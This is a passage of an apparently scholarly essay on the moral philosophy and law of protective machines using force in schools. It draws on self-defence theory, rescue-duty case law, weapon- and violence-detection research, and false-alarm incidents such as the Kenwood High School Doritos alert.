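Sometimes it is permissible to harm a person who has kept all his rights, because this prevents something much worse. In the usual example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and an engineer can divert it onto a track where it will kill one workman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such a *lesser-evil justification* requires the harm prevented to be substantially greater than the harm done, because the workman's right still counts. Many people think that those harmed for this reason have a claim to compensation.

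This cannot be the whole explanation of defensive force. Killing one murderer to save one victim leaves the number of deaths unchanged, and the murderer has no claim to compensation. The justification also doesn't cover shooting an innocent attacker to save a single victim. But it works well for less-lethal force. Pepper gel does so much less harm than a stabbing that using it is the lesser evil even if the boy is not responsible for his actions.

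Defenders of all these accounts could therefore accept the gel, although they would disagree about what the school owes the boy afterwards. If he was liable, it owes him ordinary medical care. If he was not, the school has infringed a right he still had and arguably should also compensate him. With a gun, they would disagree about whether shooting him is permissible at all. Thomson would let a stranger shoot the boy if he was having a psychotic episode, while McMahan's account gives the stranger no ground for doing so when only one life is at stake. That seems a good reason to keep lethal weapons off machines in a school, where many of the attackers would be children.

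Philosophers also disagree about how much force an attacker is liable to. McMahan thinks that a fully culpable attacker is liable to more harm than one with a partial excuse. Quong compares two sober-looking men in a bar, each about to commit the same assault. One has unknowingly been drinking alcohol because his friends spiked his soft drinks as a prank. Quong finds it implausible that the victim may hit the sober man harder, and he concludes that the importance of the threatened right sets the limit on defensive force. Quong's rule is much easier for designers of protective systems to follow, because a camera may show that one person is about to stab another but not who has been drinking or why. McMahan notes that defenders seldom have reliable information about an attacker's reasons.

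### Necessity as a trade-off

Even a fully liable attacker has a complaint if the defender could have stopped her more gently. Under the common definition of necessity, the defender must choose the least harmful way of averting the threat. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, shows that this definition fails when the options have different chances of success. Suppose that killing an attacker has a 0.9 probability of saving the victim, while disarming her has a 0.5 probability and would break one of her ribs. Taken literally, the common definition requires the defender to disarm her, because that could work and does less harm, and it would require this even if the probability were only 0.1.

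Letting the defender choose whatever works best, within the limits of proportionality, is no better. If disarming the attacker would succeed with probability 0.85 and killing her with probability 0.9, the defender could kill her. Lazar concludes that no threshold or fixed order of priority will work. The defender should compare each option with every less harmful one, and ask whether the reduced risk to the victim justifies the added risk to the attacker and to bystanders. Judging proportionality involves the same kind of comparison, but with doing no harm as the alternative.

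The harms in this comparison are *morally weighted*, meaning that harm to a liable attacker counts for less than harm to the victim or a bystander. The balance therefore changes if the attacker is innocent. Someone who accepts McMahan's account of liability should be more willing to try a slower or less certain method on the boy in a psychotic episode than on a boy who has planned a murder.

Lazar judges necessity by the evidence available to the defender. Shooting an attacker may still be necessary if a button under the desk would raise a barrier but the defender has no way of knowing about it. If alternatives the defender couldn't know about counted, almost no killing would be necessary, because a precisely aimed shot would nearly always have disabled the attacker without killing her. This standard can be stricter for a machine than for a caretaker. If the machine's sensors reliably show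 that the attacker is already letting go of the knife, its use of force may be unnecessary even when a caretaker could reasonably think force necessary.

A machine's options depend on the people who built and bought it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defender who destroys his own Taser and then has only a gun to stop an attack. Jonas Haeg argues that such a choice makes the defender's force harder to justify, though not always wrong, when the attacker is not culpable, but does not count against the defender when the attacker is culpable. On his view, a school that had bought a machine with a single harsh setting would find it harder to justify using it on a confused six-year-old than on a calculating adult.

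### What a rescuer may do, and when the victim says no

Thomson thinks that self-defence and defence of others are generally permissible in the same cases. If an attacker has lost his right not to be harmed by the victim, this is an impersonal fact about him, so a stranger can act on it too. Her main exception concerns autonomy. People may sometimes fight their own battles, even if they lose some, and a stranger who intervenes would be barging in. She says this exception stops applying well before the victim's life is at stake.

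Cécile Fabre, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defends a similar permission on different grounds. The right to use force against the attacker at first belongs only to the victim, who can transfer it to a rescuer. The rescuer may then do what the victim could have done. This fits ordinary rescues, since attackers tend to choose people too weak to defend themselves, and the right would be of little use to those people if they couldn't transfer it. It also means that the rescuer needs the victim's consent, or at least that the victim must not have validly refused.

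Other philosophers accept the requirement for different reasons. Clark thinks a victim who refuses help can give the attacker back his right not to be harmed. Jonathan Parry appeals to the general objection to benefiting people against their will, and argues that a rescuer can't justify harm by pointing to a benefit the victim has turned down. Sceptics answer that a life has value whatever its owner says, and that there is reason to prevent a wrongful attack even when the victim refuses help. They would have to show that this reason is strong enough to justify hurting somebody.

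Refusals are quite likely in practice. The boy on the floor might shout that the attacker is his brother and that nobody should hurt him. A woman might beg a household robot not to harm her husband. Her plea may express a considered choice or fear of what he will do later, and recognising the words isn't enough to tell which. An adult who lives with the robot could tell it beforehand, in calm circumstances, never to use force on a particular person. A school can't expect its pupils to give such instructions, and young children may not be able to refuse validly. Treating silence as permission seems reasonable in a school, because waiting for consent would leave most victims of a sudden attack unprotected.

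When there are several victims, one person's refusal does not necessarily rule out defending the others. Parry proposes leaving the refusing victims out of the calculation and asking whether protecting the rest is enough to justify the harm. If an attacker threatens two pupils and one asks the operator not to spray the attacker, protecting the other pupil still justifies spraying him. A refusal can change the result if the force endangers a bystander. Suppose a grenade would save five people in a lift from an attacker but kill an innocent person nearby, and that saving five lives justifies this but saving four does not. A single refusal then makes the rescue impermissible, which even people sympathetic to Parry may find hard to accept.

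### What carries over to a machine

A machine has no life of its own to favour, so Quong's prerogative gives it no permission of its own. Thomson would not base the permission to defend others on that prerogative anyway. She argues that whatever I may do to save my own life, I may surely do for someone I love, and that it would be absurd if a person could be defended only because someone loved him. If parents may favour their own child, they might be able to exercise that permission through a household robot, but philosophers disagree about whether such a permission can be transferred. The school has no such attachment to rely on, because both boys in the corridor are its pupils and it has responsibilities to each of them.

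Necessity also restricts a machine more than a person, because the machine has no life of its own to protect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a victim who can escape a murderer either by pushing the murderer off a ledge, which would break the murderer's leg, or by jumping and breaking his own arm. Most people think the victim may push. A robot in the victim's position would have only a repair bill to weigh against the broken leg. If it could protect the boy on the floor by rolling between him and the knife, it should do so and accept the damage, even though nobody could demand this of the caretaker.

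Permission to use force does not depend on who the defender is if it is based on the attacker's liability or the victim's rights. A remotely operated machine is therefore fairly easy to justify. Its operator sees the attack and acts on the victim's behalf, and the machine's spray nozzle has the same moral role as a spray canister in a caretaker's hand. An autonomous machine is harder to justify because nobody is acting on the victim's behalf at that moment.

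One view is that only an agent who grasps reasons can exercise a permission to use force. Permissions and duties guide conduct by giving someone reasons, and a dispenser cannot be guided in that way. McMahan says something close to this about the man pushed off the cliff, whose fall is neither justified nor unjustified because it isn't an exercise of responsible agency. On this view, spraying the boy is likewise neither justified nor unjustified as something the machine does. (The same claim about machines and reasons also serves as an objection to letting them decide at all.)

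One reply draws on Thomson, who argues that a person's intentions make no difference to whether he may do something. In her example, Alfred gives his dying wife what he believes is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. He is gravely at fault, yet he may give it to her because she needs it to live. If a murderous motive doesn't make an act impermissible, perhaps the absence of any motive doesn't either. But Alfred is the kind of being that can have permission to act, so his case leaves open whether something that has no reasons can have it too.

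It seems better to attribute the permission to the deployer than to the machine. Whether a school may set a machine to spray anyone who is stabbing a pupil is a question about what people may do, so it has an answer even if the machine understands nothing. A critic can still object that the school makes its choice without knowing anything about the particular attacker, whose liability to force depends on what he is doing at the time. The school is in effect acting on a prediction that the machine will respond only to people who are liable. The reliability of that prediction depends on the machine's accuracy, which has to be measured.

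If the machine sprays the wrong boy, it harms him without wronging him, much as a boulder would, but the people behind it may have wronged him. McMahan describes an official who writes dishonest legal arguments that allow interrogators to torture suspects, and holds him responsible to a significant degree for what they do, even though he never touches anyone. The school may likewise be responsible even if none of its staff were near the corridor. If the wrong boy can stop the spray by smashing the nozzle, he may surely do so, since that damages some of the school's equipment but injures nobody.

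### The comparison with the trolley problem

People often discuss robots and hard choices using the trolley problem, usually with a self-driving car in place of the trolley. Cooney and colleagues find three differences between this problem and robot self-defense. In their version of the problem, five people are somewhere they should not be, and the vehicle can spare them only by killing one person who is where he should be.

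The first difference they identify is in what is uncertain. In the trolley case, everyone knows that the vehicle will kill. In a defence case, they take it as clear that the attacker is in the wrong, but nobody knows whether the robot will protect the victim, or whether it will hurt the attacker more than he would have hurt the victim. The second difference is the effect of inaction. A vehicle that stays on course spares the person who kept to the rules, whereas a robot that does nothing abandons a person in need. The third is how often the cases arise. Vehicles are everywhere, but hardly any driver has had to choose which group of people to kill. When they were writing in 2023, self-defence robots were not in everyday use, but fights are common. They cite research in which a third of high school students reported having been in a fight recently and about 80 per cent of children aged seven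 to fifteen had witnessed one.

The third difference is a fair reason to spend more effort on defence than on trolleys. The first two leave out the most important contrast, which is that the workman on the side track has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed, while an ordinary attacker has. This is why a rescuer may kill one murderer to save one victim but may not divert a trolley onto one workman to save another person. Doing nothing is also less clearly wrong than the comparison implies, since many philosophers hold that causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, a difference that the attacker's liability overcomes.

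Cooney and colleagues chose a case in which the attacker is clearly in the wrong, but it is unclear which of the two boys on the floor is. If the one with the knife is innocent, because he is ill or has just disarmed the other, the machine would be harming someone who still has his rights, as in the trolley case. The same is true if some of the gel hits a pupil standing behind him.

### Duties to rescue and to protect

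Permission to use force does not by itself oblige a stranger to use it. Thomson thinks a third party may choose to do nothing. Fabre thinks the third party has a duty to help, at least where an innocent person faces a culpable attacker and helping would not place an excessive burden on the rescuer. The most obvious burden is danger to the rescuer, which remote operation removes. An operator who could save a boy's life by pressing a button has little excuse if she simply doesn't want to. She has a much better reason to hold back if she can't tell which boy she would be hurting.

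The common law, the basis of English and American law, does not impose a general duty to rescue. A passer-by who watches a stranger drown in shallow water has usually committed no crime and owes the family no compensation, even if he could easily have helped. Some relationships create exceptions. Parents must protect their children, and schools must take reasonable care of their pupils, which can include protecting them from one another.

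Many European countries make failure to help a crime. Section 323c of the German Criminal Code sets a maximum penalty of one year in prison for failing to help in an accident or emergency when help is necessary and can reasonably be expected. The section lists substantial danger to the helper as a reason not to expect help, so a bystander need not take on a boy with a knife, though he may have to call the police. A remote operator couldn't plead danger to herself, but a court could hardly expect her to use force that might blind the victim. Her duty would often be to raise the alarm and send someone. The duty would fall on her rather than the machine, since only a person can commit the offence.

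States have further duties, and courts disagree about how far these go. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, shot and wounded the boy and killed the boy's father. The European Court of Human Rights held that the right to life can require the authorities to protect people from criminals. The authorities must take reasonable steps within their powers when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person, but this duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden. The Court found no breach of the right to life, because it was not satisfied that the police should have recognised such a risk at any decisive stage.

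In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court took a much narrower view. Social workers in Wisconsin had recorded repeated signs that a father was beating his son, Joshua, but left the boy with him. When Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Court held that the constitutional guarantee of due process restrains the state's own conduct and does not generally oblige it to protect people from private violence. It made an exception for people whom the state holds against their will, such as prisoners. Most federal appeals courts have refused to extend that exception to pupils, even though they have to attend school.

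These cases would apply differently to a public school's machine. Under *Osman*, a camera that identifies a knife and a victim may give the school the knowledge that triggers the duty. If the alert reaches the school office and nobody acts, the school can hardly argue that it was unaware of the risk. It would not necessarily have to use the gel, since sending an adult or opening a door might be a reasonable step. Under *DeShaney*, the same failure would probably not breach the federal constitution. But the Court noted that the state had neither created the danger to Joshua nor made him more vulnerable to it, and many lower courts have inferred that a state can be responsible when it does create the danger. An automatic door that locked a pupil in with his attacker would raise the question of whether the school was responsible on that ground.

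### Whether installing a system creates a duty that it should work

A person who had no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American civil law, says that someone who undertakes to protect another person must use reasonable care. A careless protector may have to pay for the resulting injury if the carelessness increased the danger or if the injured person was relying on the protector. English courts reach similar results by asking whether the defendant assumed responsibility for the victim's safety.

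Suppose a shopping centre replaces its night guard with a robot, advertises the change, and then lets the robot's battery fail. A customer stays late because of the advertisement, and someone attacks her in front of the inactive robot. She has a good argument against the owners, because they took away one form of protection and encouraged her to rely on another. Her argument would be much weaker if they had kept the guard and added the robot without announcing it, because its failure would then have left her no worse off than if they had never bought it.

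The school's position differs because it must look after its pupils whether or not it buys a machine. Installing one changes what reasonable care involves. Having decided that the corridor needs protection, the school would find it hard to explain leaving the device untested for two years. It should also tell staff what the machine can't do, so that they don't stop watching the corridor when the nozzle covers only half of it.

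A duty of reasonable care does not guarantee rescue, since a well-maintained machine may occasionally fail without the school breaching that duty. The school owes this care both to the pupil who needs help and to the pupil who might be sprayed by mistake, and the two obligations conflict when the evidence is doubtful. If the school fears only complaints about failed rescues, it will set the machine to spray on weak evidence, and more innocent pupils will be sprayed. Injuring someone is generally harder to justify than failing to save him, so in a doubtful case the machine should call for help instead of spraying. That default becomes less defensible if the school has persuaded everyone to rely on the machine and removed the adults who might have come.

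### Asimov's inaction clause

The best-known rule about robots and rescue is Isaac Asimov's First Law, from his story "Runaround" (1942). It forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The second half makes rescue an absolute duty. Haring and co-authors, cited by Cooney and colleagues, point out that Asimov wrote his laws to show the problems that rigid rules can cause.

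The corridor case shows one such problem. The machine injures a human being if it sprays the attacker, and allows one to come to harm if it does nothing. Because the law treats both boys only as human beings, it gives the machine no reason to prefer the victim. Adding an instruction to minimise total harm would not fully solve this, since it might require the machine to let three attackers beat one victim if stopping them would cause more injury overall. Every account of liability is meant to avoid that conclusion when the attackers are culpable.

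The clause is also far too broad. People come to harm through smoking, rock climbing and playground games, and a robot required to prevent all such harm would have to interfere constantly. Cooney and colleagues consider the extreme case of a robot that prevents violence by keeping all people apart. They also mention evidence that frightening play may help protect children from anxiety disorders. The robot would also have to override a victim's valid refusal of help, because the First Law takes priority over the Second, which requires robots to obey human orders.

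Asimov considered what might happen if someone deleted the clause. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), researchers work briefly in mild radiation, and their robots keep dragging them out of it. So the researchers obtain robots whose First Law forbids injuring people but not letting them come to harm. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains that such a robot could drop a heavy weight over a man, knowing it was quick enough to catch the weight, and then decide not to. Letting go would not count as injuring him, because at that moment the robot could still save him, and afterwards the law would not require it to act.

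Her example suggests a narrower duty for protective systems. A machine that has put someone in danger, for instance by locking a door or blinding him while another person is still attacking, should do what it safely can to get him out. When other people create the danger, it makes more sense to give the machine limited permission to use force and a firm instruction to call for help. The duty to provide adequate protection then rests with the school, which can be held accountable for it.

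## Recognising an attack and telling attacker from victim

Before a machine can protect anyone, its builders have to turn the law of defence of others into questions that sensors can help to answer. These include whether the violence is unlawful, who the attacker is, whether he is still attacking, whether the object in his hand is a weapon, and whether a gentler step would work. A camera provides good evidence on some of these questions and very little on others. Cooney and colleagues also make detecting what is happening the robot's first task, followed by applying force and then calming the situation.

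### What a camera can show

A camera is most useful for telling whether an attack is still going on. If one boy attacks another with a knife in a corridor, software can check the images many times a second to see whether he raises the knife again or the two move apart. It can also detect signs of surrender, such as a knife lying on the floor. The images can't show whether an attacker who has paused is finished or only catching his breath. A microphone may help if he shouts that he is going to kill the other boy.

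Software can often identify a weapon that is in view, well lit and large enough in the image, but this does not establish that the weapon is real. In an interview published by Omnilert, a company that sells gun-detection software, a detective recalls responding to an alert at a school in East Alton-Wood River, arriving within a minute and a half and learning only on the scene that the gun was fake. The software had worked as intended, and a person looking at the same picture might well have made the same mistake.

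Whether force is lawful is much harder to see, because a wrestling match, an arrest and an assault can all involve the same holds. A mat, a referee or handcuffs can help tell them apart, but the only sign that two boys are no longer play-fighting may be that one of them says "stop".

Identifying the attacker usually depends on knowing what happened earlier. Here a fixed camera has an advantage over a caretaker who arrives after the fight has started. If the system keeps the last minute of video, the recording may show which boy drew the knife, unless the fight began somewhere without a camera, such as a toilet. The software would have to follow each boy without confusing them when they grapple, and its designers would still need a rule for cases like *Rowe*, where the first aggressor had stepped back.

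An image can't show whether a lesser step would work. The machine can sometimes find out by trying one, such as sounding a warning and checking whether the boy stops. The school can also supply facts in advance, such as which doors open and how far away the nearest adult usually is. An operator or program without those facts will tend to underestimate the alternatives.

### Detecting weapons

Gun detection is the best-developed part of this technology. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) says guns are hard to find in real footage because the video quality is often poor, the gun takes up a small part of the picture, the light changes, and other objects look similar. Knives are smaller still, and Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that experts have particular doubts about how well these systems identify knives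 and other small weapons.

*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a weapon detector trained from scratch because its developers found no public model robust enough for weapons in general. They put all weapons into a single class, reasoning that surveillance needs to establish whether a weapon is present, not what type it is. This makes sense for a system that only raises an alert, but it discards information that matters for choosing a response, because a knife, unlike a gun, is dangerous only at close range. The developers also used pictures of smartphones, wallets, banknotes and cards to train the detector to ignore them. This should reduce false alarms for those four objects, but a school contains many other things that somebody can hold like a gun.

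*Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) combines a person's posture with the appearance of the object they are holding, because methods that use only one of these make many errors in public places. Posture may help to distinguish a man aiming a pistol from a man carrying a drill, but it can also mislead, as a case in Baltimore County showed later in 2025.

*Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) adds a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text together and answers in words. The system keeps a short run of frames and uses the model in two stages to judge the threat in context. The operator then gets a structured report instead of a box drawn round an object. The corridor case needs that context, and a model of this kind might recognise a police uniform or notice that one boy is trying to back away. It might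 also misread the scene and still describe it fluently, and an operator may find a written report harder to doubt than a box. A school should ask for a test of how often the model picks the wrong boy in staged struggles where the knife changes hands, because accuracy at spotting knives doesn't measure this.

Good laboratory results don't show how well these systems work in schools. Beidi Dong, a criminologist quoted by Undark, says that firearm detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how valid they are in the real world. Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, reports that ZeroEyes, another supplier, has released few figures on accuracy or false alarms.

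### Detecting violence

Other software is designed to detect fighting, with or without a weapon. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (Coşkun, Çolhak and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of a small classifier on public video collections. The classifier takes 16 frames from a short clip and estimates the probability that the clip shows violence. Trained on SCVD, a collection of CCTV-style footage, it correctly classified about 99 per cent of SCVD's test clips, but between 63 and 70 per cent of clips from two other collections. One of these, RWF-2000, has equal numbers of fights and non-fights, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent on it.

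Training on more varied video helped. The best version trained on all three collections reached 93.5 per cent overall and about 83 per cent on RWF-2000. Versions trained without clips from RWF-2000 had reached at most 68 per cent on it. A school could therefore probably improve a detector a good deal by training it on video from its own corridors, but it would need footage of fights, and actors would have to supply most of it.

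Very high scores in older work deserve some suspicion. Coşkun and colleagues list earlier systems that reached 99 per cent on test sets including ice-hockey fights and film scenes. *FuseMamba-VD* (2025), another study of violence detection, excluded such collections because they are largely staged or sports footage. Its check for duplicates also found one test video that was identical to a training video in another collection. A single duplicate hardly changes a score, so the unfamiliar cameras are a much more likely explanation for the drop.

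For defence of others, the labels are a bigger problem than the scores. The classifier gives one label to the whole clip, so "violence" is correct for the struggle in the corridor whichever boy is the attacker. Coşkun and colleagues also left out SCVD's clips of people with weapons to keep to two labels, so even the 99 per cent score does not cover a fight over a knife. In their own system, a detection only starts an encrypted recording, which nobody can open until a majority of authorised people approve. It would be odd to let a machine spray someone without a human decision when even watching the recording needs that approval.

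Systems that look for any unusual behaviour seem to transfer even less well to new places. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, Rashidi (2026) built simple detectors from ordinary footage of one place and tested them there and elsewhere. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their average score for ranking abnormal frames above normal ones was 0.70 in the original place and 0.50 in a new one. With the threshold set to catch 90 per cent of abnormal frames, the median detector produced about 26,000 false alarms an hour on familiar scenes and 32,000 on unfamiliar ones.

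Those figures count single frames, at ten a second, and a practical system would combine neighbouring frames into far fewer alerts. Rashidi also deliberately chose simple detectors, so more advanced ones may do better. But the "anomalies" in his videos included bicycles on a footpath and people running, and a pupil running down a corridor is usually late for class rather than attacking or fleeing someone.

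### Kenwood High School, October 2025

On 20 October 2025, four boys were waiting for a lift home outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had been eating Doritos. The school district used Omnilert's software to search its camera images for guns, and the software issued an alert at 7:04 p.m.

According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), two district safety officials and a police representative had reviewed the alert and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the same alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

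The boys sued in November 2026. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises their complaint, which says that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn. The officers made all four kneel, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon. One officer thanked the boys for not running away and said that running would have been "a real problem". If the complaint is accurate, that remark shows how one error can lead to another, because a frightened boy who runs from a mistaken stop looks more like a gunman.

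Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the position and angle of Allen's hand had triggered the alert while he held something near his hip, according to The Baltimore Banner. The company also blamed the lighting on the bag. The principal had opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the image, which could hide the cancellation message, and noticed that message only after police had cleared the grounds. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports the lawsuit's claim that the software had put the probability of a gun at 90 per cent.

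Human review worked at first, since three people reached the right answer within two minutes, but the original alert stayed in circulation. If the district had connected the software to a gel nozzle that fired without approval, it would have sprayed Allen before the reviewers finished. If the nozzle had needed approval from only one of the fifteen people who received the alert, the principal might have approved the spray eleven minutes after the alert was cancelled.

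The police also received the software's doubtful classification as a report from a person. An officer would normally treat a camera alert and a call from a school as two pieces of evidence, but the caller at Kenwood was only repeating the alert.

### Antioch High School, January 2025

Nine months earlier, the same company's software had failed to raise an alarm during a real attack. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student fired ten shots within 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old girl, wounded another student and then shot himself.

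The explanations differ slightly. Musa reports in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* that the school district said the gunman was too far from the cameras. Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible. The company later told Undark that the location had cameras, but that the gunman had not brandished the gun in view of any that were running the detection software. A student he injured has sued Omnilert, and the company told WPLN News that its system "did not malfunction in any way".

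That may be true, but it gives people little reason to rely on the software. The 99 per cent detection rate applies only to guns that appear clearly in front of a camera running the software, which detected no guns in the cafeteria. This limitation will affect many attacks, because attackers commonly keep a gun hidden until just before they use it, as Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union points out in Musa's report.

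Speed is also a difficulty. Omnilert's chief executive said that the system usually starts an emergency response less than 20 seconds after detecting a weapon, but the Antioch gunman's attack was over in 17 seconds. A machine already in the cafeteria might have stopped him sooner, and this is the best practical argument for putting force at the scene. The same argument supports skipping the human check, even though that was the part of the system that got the right answer at Kenwood.

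### How many alarms are real

When attackers are very rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that one in every million people a camera scans is an armed attacker, and that the software detects 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of everyone else. For every million people scanned, it will flag on average about one attacker and 100 harmless people, so about 1 per cent of its alarms will be real.

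One in a million is probably too high for a school. The costs that Matthews gives for the Baltimore County contract imply that the district has about 110,000 pupils. If a camera scanned each of them once a day, one in a million would mean an armed attacker roughly every nine school days. If there were one attacker in ten years, only about one alarm in 20,000 would be real.

The district's record fits this pattern. The Inspector General found that Omnilert's monitoring system filtered out 96 per cent of the objects that the software first flagged. Over two years, fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts that reached the schools required a call to the police. The lawsuit describes more than 99 per cent of the alerts as false positives, but Matthews points out that this overstates the problem, because some involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look.

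Other evidence can greatly change the odds that a flagged person is an attacker. Suppose one panic-button report in ten is true, and a true report means there is one attacker in a building of 1,000 people. With the same error rates, the software now gives much better results. The table shows the average number of people it would flag in each situation.

| Situation | Attackers flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
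|---|---|---|---|
| Routine scanning of 1,000,000 people | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| Panic-button report, 1,000 people in the building | 0.099 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Gunfire that makes an attack certain, 1,000 people in the building | 0.99 | 0.1 | 91% |
| Panic-button report from a corridor with 30 people in it | 0.099 | 0.003 | 97% |

Knowing where an attack is happening helps even more than knowing for certain that there is one, because it leaves fewer harmless people for the software to flag. There is a good case for keeping a machine's ability to use force switched off until somebody in the building reports an attack nearby, although the machine then won't help a victim whom nobody has noticed.

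These calculations assume that error rates stay the same in an emergency, which is doubtful. People run, hold up phones and crouch behind furniture, and police officers arrive with guns drawn. The calculations also treat each piece of evidence as independent. A firework in a stairwell could set off a gunshot sensor and frighten a teacher into pressing the panic button, and a system that counted these as independent evidence of an attack would assign a very high probability to an attack that wasn't happening.

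Panic buttons can still be valuable. After a shooting at Apalachee High School in Georgia in September 2024, Education Week (2024) reported that officials believed the quick activation of an alert system may have saved lives. But someone has to check that the alarm is genuine. Staff at Campus Guardian Angel, a company that supplies remotely piloted drones to schools, consult the school's police officers and listen to the person raising the alarm (Colorado Sun, 2026). If that person is frantic and screaming, they take this as a strong sign that the alarm is genuine. Tone of voice may well reveal that a button was pressed by accident, but a teacher who sincerely mistakes a prop for a gun will sound just as frantic as one who has seen a real gun.

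These figures concern only whether a person is armed. In the corridor, the machine must also work out whether the armed boy is the attacker. If one in ten people holding a knife during a struggle has just taken it from someone else, a machine that detects knives perfectly and treats whoever holds one as the attacker will still be wrong one time in ten.

### Staged attacks, helpers and plain-clothes officers

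Once people know that a machine will use force, some of them will try to make it do so. A pupil could put a knife in another pupil's hand, fall to the floor and scream. Two friends might stage an attack to film the machine's response. A drama class might also stage one without thinking about the machine. If the software uses speech as evidence, an attacker can shout that he is the victim.

People already trick the police in this way. In October 2024, someone sent a crisis hotline a message claiming to be in a restroom with a gun, and Alameda High School in California received a similar one. The City of Alameda's *Swatting incident at Alameda High School* (2024) describes the messages as a likely case of *swatting*, a false report meant to draw a large police response. The officers who went to the school could look for themselves before using force. An automatic system that treated such a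 message as confirmation would remove that check. Requiring evidence from two unrelated sources would make the trick harder, though not for a group of pupils working together.

A machine can mistake a helper for an attacker even when nobody is trying to deceive it. A teacher who drags the attacker backwards by the neck looks violent, and so does a pupil who hits him with a chair. Both arrive after the fight has started and use force on someone who may have his back to them. A rule that the latest person to attack is the aggressor would label these helpers as aggressors, although the law of defence of others is meant to protect them.

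A plain-clothes officer making an arrest presents the same problem as in the old argument over the alter-ego rule. The school could give officers and staff badges that transmit a signal to the machine. This would prevent some mistakes, but an attacker could steal a badge, an officer wearing one may be using unlawful force, and a passer-by would not have one. The machine should probably treat a badge as evidence that the wearer is a helper, without making the wearer immune from its actions.

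### Unequal errors between groups

Allen is Black, and his family believes that race played a part at Kenwood. The Inspector General had also received complaints that the software targeted pupils of colour more than others. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the investigation found no evidence of bias. According to the Baltimore Banner, this was because the software does not factor in race or gender and analyses only a moving object.

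A program that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about one group than another, for instance if dark objects stand out less clearly against dark skin in poor light. ZeroEyes told Undark that its product carries no risk of bias by skin colour because it uses no facial recognition, but software without facial recognition can also make more mistakes about one group. Checking for bias requires counting how many unarmed people the software flags in each group, and how many armed people it misses.

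Rare errors are hard to compare between groups. If the software wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of scans of one group and 0.02 per cent of another, the school would expect ten false alarms in the first group and twenty in the second after 100,000 scans of each, a difference that could easily be chance. Baltimore County is better placed than most to compare error rates because its staff have received thousands of alerts, but it would need to record who appeared in each alert and how often the cameras scan each group.

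People can also add bias when they respond to an alert. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have contacted the police if the boys had been white. Testing the detector would not answer his question, which is about how the principal used the alert. Disability could also cause unequal errors. A deaf pupil may seem to ignore a spoken warning, and a pupil with involuntary movements may seem not to have surrendered.

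### How well people do

Trained people can fail badly at finding weapons, so it would be unfair to compare these machines with a perfect observer. TIME reported on an older series of tests in which undercover agents got weapons and other contraband past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Searching for hidden objects is a different task from watching a fight, so the result doesn't give an error rate for caretakers. Scanners can also miss weapons. Undark describes a student in Utica, New York, who took a hunting knife through an AI-enhanced scanner in 2022 and later, according to police, attacked a classmate with it.

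People also misjudge attacks that happen near them. When Kitty Genovese was murdered in New York in 1964, residents ignored her cries for help, misinterpreted them or did not hear them, according to Cooney and colleagues. Adding human review to a machine does not guarantee a better answer either. At a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, ZeroEyes' software mistook a clarinet for a gun, and the company's human analysts failed to stop the alert. The principal's message to parents, which Jacobs quotes, warned about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, so the pupil may have been holding the clarinet like a rifle.

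A fair comparison of people and software would show both the same struggles from the same angle, give them the same few seconds to decide, and count how often each identified the wrong person as the attacker. It should also include people at the scene, because they have information that a remote operator lacks. They can ask who a weapon belongs to, and they may know the people fighting.

Knowing a person's history can help identify an attacker, but it can also mislead. The Antioch gunman had recently been suspended for threatening another student with a box cutter, and a teacher who knew this would have had good reason to take him seriously. If a school gave its machine the same disciplinary records, the machine would be quicker to identify a boy with a violent past as the attacker, even when he had just taken a knife away from somebody else.

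## Choosing the least harmful response

Suppose the camera in the school corridor has recorded one boy drawing a knife and moving to attack another. The operator is fairly sure which boy is the attacker, but she still has to decide what to do to him. On Lazar's account of necessity, she may choose a more harmful response only if it adds enough safety to justify the extra harm. So somebody has to know what each of the machine's responses can stop, how it fails and who else it might hurt. The operator can't find this out in four seconds, so the people who buy the machine have to find it out beforehand.

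### Alerts, warnings, light and noise

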